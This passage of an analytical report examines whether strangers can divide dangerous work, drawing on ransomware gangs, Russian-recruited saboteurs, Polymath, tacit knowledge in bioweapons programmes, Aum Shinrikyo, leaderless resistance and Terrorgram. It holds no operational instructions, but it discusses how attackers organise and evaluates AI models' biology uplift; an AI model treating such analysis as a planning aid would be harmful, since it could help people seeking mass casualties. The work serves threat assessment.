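Strangers divide criminal work most successfully in ransomware, in which hackers lock an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. Developers write and maintain the software. Access sellers break into companies' networks and sell the access. Affiliates use both to carry out the attack, and commonly keep 70–80% of the ransom and pass the rest to the developers. Hardly anyone needs all of these skills, and partners don't need to know each other's real names.

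Criminals who work with strangers can't sue a partner who cheats, so they rely on other safeguards. Sellers on criminal forums build up reputations, intermediaries hold a buyer's money until the goods prove genuine, and moderators settle disputes. The parts of a job are also easy to check. A buyer can test a stolen password, for example, by trying to log in. But these arrangements can fail when the stakes are high. In March 2024 an affiliate of the ransomware group ALPHV complained on a forum that the developers had kept all of a $22 million ransom from an attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. The developers then closed the operation.

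The fullest record of a ransomware business comes from Conti, one of the largest groups. Somebody, probably a Ukrainian researcher, leaked its internal chats in February 2022 after it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the chats, Conti looks much more like a company than a crowd. Krebs on Security (2022) quotes a manager who put the payroll at 87 salaried employees in July 2021. According to *The Workaday Life of the World's Most Dangerous Ransomware Gang*, ordinary programmers earned $1,500 to $2,000 a month, paid on the 1st and 15th, while negotiators could take a cut of the ransom. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* describes specialist testers who checked the group's programs against commercial security products. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) used the chats to trace over $80 million in ransom payments.

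Conti kept much of its skilled work on the payroll, though it also bought single services from outsiders. Krebs on Security reports that one member claimed to know a journalist who would help intimidate victims for 5% of the payout. KELA's *Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data* (2022) found that the group's members were at first attackers who belonged to no particular ransomware group and discussed several brands as separate projects. They became an organisation as their work continued. They could have kept trading with each other as strangers, but they apparently found it worthwhile to have managers.

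Scattered Spider is security researchers' name for a loosely connected, shifting set of mostly young English speakers who meet in online chats and are known for talking their way into companies by impersonating employees. Their 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts combined their fluency in English with ransomware written by another group, ALPHV. Despite Scattered Spider's loose structure, American prosecutors charged five alleged members in November 2024, and a court sentenced one of them, Noah Urban, to ten years in prison in August 2025.

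Ransomware is the best evidence that anonymous criminals can divide skilled work, but it has two advantages that a plot to kill thousands would lack. First, a ransomware group attacks many companies, so one failure matters little and partners learn who is reliable. A mass killing is more likely to be a single attempt by people who haven't worked together before. Second, ransomware pays, and far more people will steal for a share of millions than will commit mass murder for nothing. If one person in 10,000 were willing instead of one in a million, the billion people in the matching example would include 100,000 willing people instead of 1,000, which would make partners much easier to find.

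### Saboteurs hired online

On the night of 20 March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. According to the British investigation, they did not know they were working for Russia (Sahuquillo, 2026, *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*). Dylan Earl, the 20-year-old who led the group, was in contact with the Russian paramilitary organisation Wagner through Telegram.

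Western governments attribute many such attacks to Russia, which denies the accusations. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), an update by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism and the think tank GLOBSEC, counts 151 incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026 and identifies 172 people who took part. About 95% of them had no formal affiliation with Russian intelligence, and money was the most important motive. About 90% acted with at least one other person, although newspapers often describe a lone "disposable agent".

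It is hard to tell whether the attacks are becoming more frequent. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites another institute's count of two incidents of arson or serious sabotage in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. S&P Global (2025) reported a decline in 2025 and expected a rise in 2026. But cases often become public only after long investigations. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its update, 29 dated from before the second half of 2025, so recent figures are probably too low.

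Estimates of the failure rate conflict. The first edition of the ICCT and GLOBSEC count covered 110 incidents up to July 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. Authorities foiled 21 of them and the other 89 were carried out, a failure rate of 19%. But European security services report that they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, according to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*. Both could be true, because foiled plots, unlike warehouse fires, may stay secret and be left out of the count.

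An arrest rate is even harder to work out, because researchers learn about many perpetrators from arrests and trials, so those who are never caught are likely to be missing from the data. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and investigators there rarely identify the perpetrators. Those who are identified may not escape arrest by crossing a border. Jauns.lv's *Kas ir cilvēki, kuri izpilda Maskavas pasūtījumus* describes two Moldovan cousins who burned a restaurant in Estonia in January 2025. Police caught them in Italy, and an Estonian court sentenced both, although one had not known of the Russian connection.

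A plot in Lithuania in September 2024 shows how the organisers divide the work. The target was a company in Šiauliai that stored radio equipment meant for Ukraine. RTVE's *De Telegram al sabotaje* (2026) reports that two men came to burn the equipment but fled when they saw a police car. Five days later another pair lit a fire that did little damage, and left the country believing they had succeeded. The next day a woman arrived from Russia to inspect the result, and police arrested her before she could leave. Six people are now on trial. The prosecutor says people in Russia linked to the GRU, the country's military intelligence service, gave the instructions.

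The plan had separate people for each stage and a second team when the first one failed, but it achieved almost nothing. Other remote organisers have had similar trouble. Fakti.bg's *How a Cuban dance teacher organized sabotage for Russia*, which reports a DW investigation, describes a recruiter known as "Dios" who hired at least a dozen people for sabotage in at least four EU countries. One recruit, a former Colombian soldier, never met Dios in person. Police in Romania arrested him after he had taken photographs but before he had burned anything. Not all of the other recruits completed their tasks either.

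Neither side trusts the other much. RUSI reports that many saboteurs never receive the promised sums. The teenager who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius got a used car instead of €10,000. A state can tolerate this because it can replace disappointed recruits, and even a failed attack may frighten people and occupy the police. A small actor planning a single catastrophic attack could not tolerate losing recruits this way.

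The campaign is also more organised than it looks to the agents at the bottom. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) analysed 145 of these agents and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations and over a quarter had worked in several countries. The networks above them were highly hierarchical. According to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Poland's internal security service reported in May 2026 that Russia was moving from individual recruits to "professional" networks. If that is right, even a well-funded state found casual labour inadequate for its aims.

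Russia, a large state, chose the targets, made the plans, provided the money and replaced the people who failed, while strangers did the simple parts. These cases therefore don't show that the strangers could have organised the attacks by themselves. None of the attacks came close to killing thousands of people.

### Which jobs strangers can split

Strangers work together best when each part of a job is independent and easy to check. Balloon sightings and stolen passwords meet both conditions, but arson meets them less clearly. The London arsonists filmed their fire, while in Lithuania the organisers sent an inspector, and the police caught her.

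Jobs whose parts must fit together are much harder to divide among strangers. In DARPA's 2011 Shredder Challenge, teams tried to reassemble shredded documents, in which a scrap of paper is in the right place only if its neighbours are too. The best crowdsourced entry, led by a member of the winning balloon team, did not finish, partly because saboteurs repeatedly undid other people's work. A misplaced scrap can mislead everyone working near it, while a false balloon report wastes only a little of one checker's time.

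Making parts fit together also gets harder as the number of parts grows. If every part has to be compatible with every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that must fit among *n* parts. The table gives the chance that everything fits, assuming the pairs are independent.

| Parts | Pairs | If each pair fits 99% of the time | If each pair fits 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99% | 90% |
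| 5 | 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 10 | 45 | 64% | 0.9% |

Few real projects are as tangled as this, and engineers simplify them by agreeing on standards in advance. But somebody has to set the standards, test the assembled result and send faulty parts back. No one in a group of scattered strangers has the authority to do that unless the group creates a hierarchy, as Conti's members did. The work is harder if it depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice or by working beside each other.

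The harm from separable jobs usually grows in proportion to the number of attacks. A hundred pairs of arsonists can start a hundred fires, which raises the attempt rate but not the severity of each fire. An important exception is a set of simple attacks timed to hit a system whose parts depend on each other, like the attack on the power grid that Homer-Dixon imagined. Failures would spread from one part to another, so the total harm would exceed the sum of what each attack could do alone. The attackers would need good timing and a good choice of targets more than a rare combination of skills.

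## How expertise is shared, and what cannot be passed on at a distance

People who divide a job among strangers also have to learn from strangers, and the internet has made one kind of learning very easy. Suppose the owner of an old sewing machine can't work out why it skips stitches. She describes the fault on a forum, and somebody who once had the same trouble answers. Another reader corrects the answer for her model. The thread stays online, so the next owner with that fault can find the remedy without asking.

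Much of the benefit comes from being able to ask more people. If one person in a thousand knows the remedy, a beginner has about a 2% chance of getting it from 20 acquaintances and a 99% chance of getting it from 5,000 forum readers. Steiner calls such a task disjunctive because one right answer is enough. Since readers can correct each other, she can rely on people whose competence she can't judge, provided somebody can recognise the right answer. The weakness is that her question often leaves out the detail an expert would need, because she doesn't know it matters.

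### Polymath

The best-measured case of people solving a hard problem this way comes from mathematics. Early in 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a simpler proof of a known theorem. Roughly, anyone who fills a fixed share of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* explains that mathematicians had known this since 1991, but the existing proof used sophisticated tools from other branches of the subject.

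Gowers announced a solution within six weeks. In an article for *Nature*, he and the physicist Michael Nielsen counted 27 people who had made about 800 substantive comments in 37 days. Justin Cranshaw and Niki Kittur of Carnegie Mellon University later mapped 1,228 comments and ranked them by their importance to the final proof. Gowers and his fellow mathematician Terence Tao wrote the most and ranked among the highest. But some people who commented only a few times also had a large influence, and a comment's importance did not depend on its author's seniority.

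Scientific American, however, called the project partly a disappointment because just six people, all professional mathematicians, ended up doing the work. The two accounts are compatible, because an occasional visitor can supply a crucial hint while a small core does most of the work. The core has to be skilled enough to see which hints are worth following.

The core also had to assemble the result into a conventional paper, which took until October because the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments. A wiki helped by collecting the main ideas in one place. Nielsen, in *Update on the polymath project*, compares such a record to the public tree of possible moves that Irina Krush, a young chess champion, kept when thousands of people played the world champion Garry Kasparov online in 1999. The tree let newcomers join in the middle of the game without reading everything that others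 had already said.

Later projects had more mixed results. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Doing maths on the internet*, the fifth Polymath project contributed to a proof that Tao published in 2015, but Tao completed it himself. In Inverse's *Dream Teams*, Kittur explains why such collaborations are rare by calling the first one "a bit of a perfect storm". Smaller exchanges are far more common. Tausczik, Kittur and Kraut studied MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians post small problems, and found that contributors reach answers in several ways, including improving each other's partial solutions step by step.

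Mathematics is close to ideal for collaboration at a distance because an argument can be written out in full and checked just by reading it. A bread recipe, by contrast, has to be tested by baking. The Polymath contributors could also work openly, which plotters can't do.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

**Explicit knowledge** is knowledge that people can write down and send, such as a proof, a parts list or a bus timetable. **Tacit knowledge** is practised skill that instructions do not fully convey.

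The sociologist Harry Collins studied how tacit knowledge moves between laboratories. In one case, Russian physicists had measured how slowly the vibrations in a sapphire crystal die away. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat the measurement, although the Russians had published it, and Collins blamed the delay partly on missing tacit knowledge. The Western physicists were professionals with good equipment and didn't need to work in secret.

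Tacit knowledge comes in three kinds, and they differ a great deal in how well they travel.

Weak tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could put into words but hasn't. A grandmother's cake recipe may leave out that her oven runs hot, because she has stopped noticing it. Experts also leave things out on purpose, or because they don't realise the learner needs them.

**Somatic** tacit knowledge is in the body. A child can memorise every rule of balance and still fall off a bicycle.

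**Communal** tacit knowledge belongs to a group and its habits. A cyclist who balances well may still be unsafe in a foreign city until she learns what drivers there expect of her. Cooks in a restaurant kitchen similarly understand who will do what next, and no single cook could write it all down.

| Kind | What a video conveys | What a live remote expert adds | What the learner still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
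| Weak | Details that the writer forgot to mention | Most of the rest, if one of them notices the gap | Little |
| Somatic | What a good performance looks like | Correction of visible mistakes | Practice |
| Communal | A few examples | Explanations of some customs | Time among the people concerned |

A live expert is much more useful than a manual because he can see mistakes that the learner doesn't know she is making. But video doesn't transmit the stiffness of dough or the smell of something about to burn. Live teaching also takes up the expert's time, perhaps for weeks, while a written answer takes him a few minutes once.

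### Why well-funded state programmes struggled

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose study of five biological weapons programmes came up earlier, has made the fullest case that tacit knowledge limits what weapons programmes can do. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), she disputes the assumption that knowledge spreads freely once it is published.

One of her examples is an influenza study that caused a public dispute over whether terrorists could copy it from a journal. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a collection of reviews of her book by Eden, Egert and colleagues, reports that the scientists spent ten years preparing the experiment and four carrying it out. The work depended on a large team in one place, and the published article was eight pages long.

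Continuity also matters. When the United States and the Soviet Union moved work from one site or team to another, they suffered long delays, repeated failures and extra costs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on the management researchers Linda Argote and Paul Ingram, who hold that an organisation's knowledge lies partly in who does which task with which tools. For example, a restaurant that sends its recipes and head chef to a new building still leaves behind some of what made the food good.

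Poor management then wasted much of the knowledge these programmes did have. Soviet staff concentrated on following the "correct" procedures and sometimes faked results. Iraq replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. The American programme was repeatedly reorganised, and after almost three decades it could research, produce and test, but it had no weapon that suited its own armed forces. An earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), adds that secrecy makes these problems worse because it restricts who may learn from whom.

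On this account, a loosely connected group can easily collect documents, but it lacks the stable set of people, tasks and tools in which the knowledge that documents don't contain could build up.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, admires the book but says it never defines exactly what would count as success. An army wants a weapon with predictable effects that spares its own soldiers, so a programme can fail by military standards and still be very dangerous. Hymans points to a 1979 leak from a Soviet plant that he thinks might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. He also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as the book describes. He suggests that the programme's enormous size gave scientists room to escape interference from Moscow.

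Both objections are reasonable, and they suggest that bad organisation slows a rich state without stopping it. They give less reason to think a small actor could overcome the same problems, because the Soviet Union could sustain decades of waste and its scientists could draw on a long national tradition of research in the relevant fields.

### Can a group buy the skill instead?

Some people expect kits, automated equipment and commercial services to replace hands-on skill in biology, much as a bread machine spares a home baker from knowing how dough should feel. Lynn Eden, who introduces the reviews, describes several steps in this direction, including the automated construction of DNA, standardised biological parts and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which scientists announced in 2012, when the book was nearly finished. Daniel Gerstein, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security,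 wrote in 2015 that the world was "literally one rogue microbiologist away" from a potentially devastating attack. A reader's *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* praises much of the book but calls its author too optimistic in believing that progress in biotechnology won't drastically erode the barriers.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people wrongly treat new equipment as a black box that works for anyone. In the cases she studied, programmes with similar access to materials, documents and machines got very different results. Philip Egert, another reviewer, adds that professional life scientists often can't reproduce each other's published findings, even with modern equipment and nothing to hide.

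A purchase replaces only the skill that somebody sells. The buyer still has to know what to order, judge whether it is any good and make it work with everything else. A kit does not provide slow testing under real conditions, which Montague considers the hardest step. A seller who does the skilled part also learns something about the customer, and may refuse or report an order.

Eden proposes asking, for each new tool, which skills it still requires, how often it fails and what its failures depend on. These questions are better than asking whether biology in general is becoming easy, because a tool can remove the need for skill in one task and leave the next task as hard as before.

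Recent tests of AI systems provide some evidence about whether expertise can be shared at a distance, though only in the form of advice. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports a result that OpenAI published in August 2025. On a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Some of those models were open-weight, so anyone could download them.

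The result is striking, but a question-and-answer test can cover only what someone has put into words. It measures the weak kind of tacit knowledge, or the part of it that experts have now written down. It can't measure whether a person can carry out a procedure correctly by hand, or whether five people can work together for a year. Trials that put beginners in real laboratories with AI assistance come closer to testing these abilities, and the section on AI describes them.

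Zhang proposes describing a possible attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A group can gain a great deal of knowledge without gaining any organisational capacity. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs", which already have laboratories and staff, to develop weapons of mass destruction. If written advice is becoming plentiful, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about practice and organisation becomes more important, and the 2025 test does not weaken it.

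### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had more money, trained people and time than almost any other group of its kind, so its history helps show what remains difficult even with plenty of all three. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. The team published its findings in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security, and revised them in a second edition, which also appeared in Japanese as *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012).

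Aum began as a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, later known as Shoko Asahara, opened in Tokyo in 1984. It had about 1,300 followers by July 1987 and about 4,000 at the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. Aum was far too large to count as a small group, but roughly a dozen leaders handled most of the weapons work.

Followers who renounced the world gave the sect everything they owned, and others paid thousands of dollars for a single initiation. Two US Senate staff members put the sect's assets at more than $1 billion in a statement to a 1995 Senate hearing, which a blog reposted as *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult* (Sopko and Edelman, 2013). The sect could spend about $7 million on the parliamentary election of February 1990, in which Asahara received 1,783 votes and none of his candidates won. The defeat hardened his belief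 that ordinary people were not worth saving, and he ordered work on biological weapons soon afterwards.

The leaders were well educated. Hideo Murai had studied physics and done research at a steel company. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had done graduate research on viruses. Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. The Senate staff report, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, says that Tsuchiya reportedly joined because the sect had better research facilities than his university. Danzig's team writes instead that he had taken up yoga to make sense of strange feelings, then had an out-of-body experience at his first session with the sect.

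Aum's biological programme failed completely. The group released large quantities of what it had made, more than once, and apparently harmed no one. Members who were accidentally exposed to the material stayed well. Bleek thinks the programme had so many problems that solving any one of them would not have helped, as the O-ring model predicts for a long chain of steps. He also stresses that the group lacked tacit knowledge. Endo had trained with viruses, but the programme worked with bacteria.

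Aum released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing seven people and injuring 600, and attacked the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, killing 13 and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). Even so, Aum never achieved what it had planned. Danzig's team concluded in the second edition that the sect had made a considerable amount of sarin in the laboratory but none in its factory. Nakagawa believed that it would have reached mass production within a few more years.

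The biological and chemical programmes had the same leader, funding and secrecy. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains their different results by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. This fits the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge well. But Tsuchiya's training also suited his chemical work better than Endo's suited his biological work, so the comparison can't show whether the results differed because of the kind of work or because of how well each man's training prepared him for it.

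#### How secrecy and hierarchy got in the way

Aum's leaders did most of the sensitive work themselves. Danzig and colleagues found that this protected the secret but cut the programmes off from much of the skill available to them, and they expect other groups to face the same dilemma. Some of Aum's thousands of members might have noticed what was going wrong, but the leaders couldn't consult them without revealing the secret. Aum also preferred to do in-house work that outsiders could have done more efficiently, partly for secrecy and partly because its leaders thought this would be quicker and cheaper.

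Hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the programmes, but it also left the decisions to people who were badly placed to judge the science. Asahara's interests changed quickly, and the sect spent money on a military helicopter, on land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium, and on research into machines that would cause earthquakes.

Disagreeing with Asahara was dangerous. In 1989 he had a follower killed for wanting to leave. When Nakagawa became distressed after taking part in the murder of a lawyer and his family, Asahara had him locked in a tiny cell for a month with recorded sermons playing day and night. People who fear such punishment have strong reasons not to report that a favoured project is failing. In the Polymath project, by contrast, anyone could correct Gowers within minutes without being punished.

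The police were slow to investigate, but they also interrupted the work. When they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the sect expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the sect also lost tacit knowledge when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

The organisation collapsed quickly after the Tokyo attack. Police raided it two days later and arrested Asahara on 16 May. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* estimates that 80 to 90 percent of members left.

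#### What the case can and can't tell us

Aum shows that a close-knit group with plenty of money, several scientists and about five years to work can still fall well short of killing thousands. It also shows that such a group may persist through many failures and eventually kill, which is why Danzig's team warns against taking comfort from the failures. The evidence is limited, because the prison interviews lasted an hour at most, the team could not record them, and Endo never took part. Bleek adds that one very strange sect is a weak basis for general rules.

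Drawing conclusions about loosely connected groups is even harder. Aum hardly tried to learn from strangers and operated before most people had the internet, so we can't infer from its record how much online advice would have helped. A loose group might avoid some of Aum's mistakes, because it has no guru to force a bad idea on everyone else and its members can look for skills well beyond a dozen believers.

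But a loose group, whose members barely know each other and can stop replying, would also lack most of what kept Aum going. The sect had shared premises, a common fund and full-time workers who lived together, and it could keep trying after each failure.

### What a network changes

To see how the two kinds of knowledge combine, suppose a lawful but difficult project, such as restoring a historic pipe organ, has ten steps that must all succeed. Eight depend on explicit knowledge and two on tacit skill.

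| Help available | Success per explicit step | Success per tacit step | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 0.07% |
| Good online advice | 95% | 20% | 2.7% |
| Experienced team, no online advice | 60% | 80% | 1.1% |
| Both | 95% | 80% | 42% |

Online advice makes the beginners about 40 times as likely to succeed, but they still fail 97 times out of 100. The experienced team's chances rise by about the same factor, from 1.1% to 42%, which is a far larger absolute gain. If real projects resemble this one, easy access to expertise adds most to the danger from groups that already have practised people working together, which are the groups least like a network of strangers.

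A network can't transmit an organ builder's touch, but it may also get around the problem by finding an organ builder. This works well when he can do his part alone and send the result. When the work has to happen in one room, he must join the others in person, and they must learn to work as a team. No member can bring that knowledge with him, because the group develops it only after working together for some time.

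## How attacks spread without a leader or a plan

Some attacks don't need a team, because one person can copy them from the news. In **leaderless action**, people who share a cause each decide to attack without orders. Often the only link between them is a public example. Knitted lamp post covers spread the same way. Somebody sees a photograph and decorates a lamp post in her own town, and a photograph of hers prompts somebody else to do the same.

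If each attack inspires *r* more on average, and *r* is below 1, one original attack leads to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) attacks in total, including the first. That is two attacks if *r* is 0.5 and ten if *r* is 0.9. The recruiting chains in the balloon hunt died out after about five people because their *r* was 0.8. If *r* rises above 1, the number of attacks can keep growing until something else stops it. Wider publicity can raise *r*, and so sharply raise the attempt rate, without making any single attack worse.

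### From phantom cells to netwar

The white supremacist Louis Beam made the idea of "leaderless resistance" famous. He published an essay on it in 1983 and again in 1992, according to Garfinkel's *Leaderless resistance today*. Beam credited the strategy to Ulius Amoss, supposedly an American intelligence officer who had feared a Communist takeover in the early 1960s. *'Leaderless Resistance'*, a journal article on the strategy's American origins, traces the practice to a neo-Nazi group of the early 1970s, before Beam's essay. The essay reached most of its readers after October 1992, when Beam spoke at a meeting in Estes Park, Colorado, and the organiser printed the essay in his report, as the think tank FDD (2010) recounts.

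Beam argued that an organisation shaped like a pyramid is easy to destroy because one informer can expose the whole chain of command. He proposed "phantom cells" that would report to nobody and have little contact with each other. He thought the cells would still act alike because people with the same outlook react to events in the same way.

Garfinkel adds that the news media do much of the coordinating. Reporters cover a successful attack, sympathisers copy it, and everyone forgets the failures. His examples include the Earth Liberation Front, whose supporters burned property in defence of nature. It had no membership, and anyone who followed its three published guidelines could act in its name. When one supporter attacked a dealership that sold large cars, others got the idea of doing the same. One guideline required precautions against hurting people or animals, and the most costly action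 in Garfinkel's chronology, a 1998 fire at a Colorado ski resort, destroyed $12 million of property. A movement's published rules can therefore limit the severity of its attacks even when nobody is in charge.

Garfinkel thinks a movement that adopts leaderless resistance is admitting failure. It can keep up a campaign of damage and occasional killing, but political change requires organisation and decisions.

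In *Information-Age Terrorism*, Arquilla, Ronfeldt and Zanini (2000) used the word **netwar** for conflict in which dispersed small groups coordinate over networks without a central command. Unlike Beam's cells, these groups communicate with each other. They may form a chain, as smugglers do, a star around one central group, or an "all-channel" network in which every group has a link to every other. Ten groups need nine links in a chain but 45 in an all-channel network, which helps explain why all-channel networks were hard to sustain. Arquilla and his co-authors expected cheap communication to make them easier to sustain. Groups could then "swarm", converging on a target from several directions and scattering again, guided by a shared doctrine instead of orders.

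Their examples ranged from the Palestinian organisation Hamas to the Zapatistas, a Mexican rebel movement with many supporters in peaceful campaigning organisations. A category this broad is hard to test because its groups differ widely in how much leadership they have.

### Robb's open-source warfare

John Robb, a former American military pilot, developed the idea further in *Brave New War* (2007), drawing on the insurgency in Iraq. His argument has five steps.

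1. Modern societies depend on networks for electricity, fuel and communications, and the loss of a few critical points can disrupt a whole network.
2. An attack on such a point can cost very little compared with the damage. Robb estimated that one attack on an Iraqi pipeline cost about $2,000 and lost the country $500 million in oil revenue, or 250,000 times as much.
3. A small group can therefore do strategic damage without defeating an army or holding territory.
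4. Many small groups can improve their methods together without agreeing on their aims. Each tries something, and the others copy what works and build on it. Robb called this **open-source warfare**, after software whose code anyone may read and change.
5. As technology improves, fewer people are needed, until one individual can declare war on the world and win.

The first two steps have some support, though Robb probably overstates them. Glenn Reynolds, reviewing the book for City Journal, points out that air forces have tried to disrupt enemy systems for nearly a century and have always found it harder than they expected, because the other side reroutes and repairs. But he agrees that these systems are fragile. In 2003 a blackout in the north-eastern United States left 40 million people without power even though nobody had attacked the grid, although power returned within hours or days.

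Scattered armed groups resemble open-source software projects only in part. A programmer can read another programmer's code, run it and see where it fails. A group that learns about another group's attack from the news sees the result but little of the preparation. Most successful open-source projects also have maintainers who decide which changes to accept, and scattered armed groups have nobody who does this.

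The last step, the forecast that one person could defeat the world, doesn't follow from the others. Open-source warfare depends on many groups learning from each other, and such a person would need no network. The forecast depends on progress in weapons and the fragility of society, so the success of loose networks in Iraq is not evidence for it.

### Tucker's doubts

Tucker examined the idea of a "new terrorism" in 2001 and found little that was new. Amateurs were not new, because all terrorists start as amateurs. Loose organisation was not new either. The Palestine Liberation Organization had long been made up of factions with different policies, and by some reports it had links with up to 21 outside organisations. West Germany's Red Army Faction was more a collection of people with a common purpose than an army. Networks like the one around Osama bin Laden existed in Iran in the 1940s.

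Tucker also checked whether terrorism was becoming deadlier, using US State Department figures for international attacks. Deaths per incident rose from 0.55 in 1969–1980 to 0.73 in 1987–1999, but the steepest rise came in the late 1970s. Casualties (deaths and injuries) reached 10.68 per incident in 1995–1999, but fell to 3.70 when he removed the three worst attacks, which made up 0.17% of the incidents and caused 67% of the casualties. This is a good reason to doubt a general trend, but the attacks he removed are the ones that matter most for assessing the risk of catastrophe.

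Tucker's argument about what networks can do has lasted better. Independent members react quickly but are harder to coordinate, which makes complex tasks more difficult. One cell can also seriously set back a whole movement, as happened in 1970 when a cell of the Front for the Liberation of Quebec kidnapped and murdered the minister Pierre Laporte. People who come together for one attack and then disband have little chance to train or learn from mistakes. Tucker thought that a network structure might be a sign of distress, and Beam said much the same when he called leaderless resistance "a child of necessity".

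In a 2001 article that doesn't mention September 11, Tucker judged that the new terrorists probably lacked the planning and logistics for a coordinated string of mass-casualty attacks in a rich country. Al-Qaeda coordinated four hijackings in one morning that September, so he was too reassuring. But he had also written that bin Laden's organisation was better organised and financed than most, and that it had needed a state's support. Because the hijackers had leaders, money and a base in Afghanistan, September 11 shows what a small actor with an organisation can do, but it is weak evidence about leaderless action.

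### The statistics of attack sizes

Tucker's three extreme attacks fit a pattern that other researchers later measured. Bohorquez, Gourley and colleagues (2009), in *Common Ecology Quantifies Human Insurgency*, collected 54,679 violent events from nine insurgencies, including those in Iraq, Afghanistan and Colombia. In each, the sizes of attacks roughly followed a power law, with many small events and a few enormous ones:

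probability of an attack with *x* casualties ∝ *x*^(−α)

The exponent α was usually close to 2.5. At that value, attacks with at least 10 casualties are about 32 times as common as attacks with at least 100.

To explain this, they modelled an insurgency as a fixed amount of fighting strength divided among groups that keep changing. At each step the model picks a group at random, with stronger groups more likely to be picked. Usually the group merges with another, but occasionally it breaks up completely. After many steps there are many small groups and a few large ones, and their strengths follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5. If a group causes casualties in proportion to its strength, attack sizes follow the same law. The model produces this pattern without an overall leader. Groups in the model also use shared public information, such as the news, to decide when to act, which reproduces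 the bursts of attacks in the data.

If attack sizes do follow this law, imitation can affect severity by increasing the number of attacks. The death toll of the deadliest of *n* attacks tends to grow in proportion to *n*^(2/3), so ten times as many attacks would make the worst one about 4.6 times as deadly, even if no attacker became more capable. This can't be extended to millions of deaths, because the data cover guns and bombs, and there is no evidence in them that the same law would hold for harm that needs a different kind of weapon.

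The model is open to several objections. Much of the data comes from press reports, which miss small attacks. Many different processes produce power laws, so a good fit doesn't prove that groups really merge and split this way. Colombia's main guerrilla army had ranks and a central command, yet its war fits the pattern, so we can't use the pattern to tell whether a movement is leaderless. The assumption that stronger groups cause deadlier attacks is also hard to reconcile with Clauset and Gleditsch's finding that severity did not depend on an organisation's size. The two may be compatible, because the groups in the model are temporary fighting units, while Clauset and Gleditsch studied whole organisations.

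*New Online Ecology of Adversarial Aggregates* (Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) looked for the same merging and splitting online. The researchers tracked 196 groups that supported Islamic State, with a total of 108,086 followers, on the Russian social network VKontakte during the first eight months of 2015. Small groups grew into larger ones until moderators closed them, and some survived by changing their names, hiding or reappearing under a new identity. The researchers found that new groups had appeared faster and faster before Islamic State's assault on the Syrian town of Kobani in September 2014, and suggested that such surges might give warning of attacks.

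One assault is very little evidence for a warning system, especially when the researchers already knew its date. An army, rather than its online supporters, planned that assault, so the surge may have been a response to events in the war. The sample also comes from one platform, and most people who follow an extremist page never attack anyone. The study is better evidence about how supporters regroup than about how attacks happen.

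### Terrorgram

Terrorgram, a network of neo-Nazi channels and chat groups on the messaging service Telegram, is a recent and well-documented attempt to produce leaderless attacks. Its members believed in accelerationism, the doctrine that people should use violence to hasten the collapse of modern society.

According to an investigation by ProPublica and the television programme FRONTLINE, the Terrorgram network grew from lists of allied channels that Pavol Beňadik in Slovakia and Matthew Althorpe in Canada began circulating in the summer of 2019. It started with seven accounts, and a German research centre later tracked about 400 channels and 200 group chats. By 2021 the two men had also formed a small secret group, the Terrorgram Collective, which came to include at least six other people in five countries. The group produced propaganda, instructions and lists of targets, which the wider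 network passed on.

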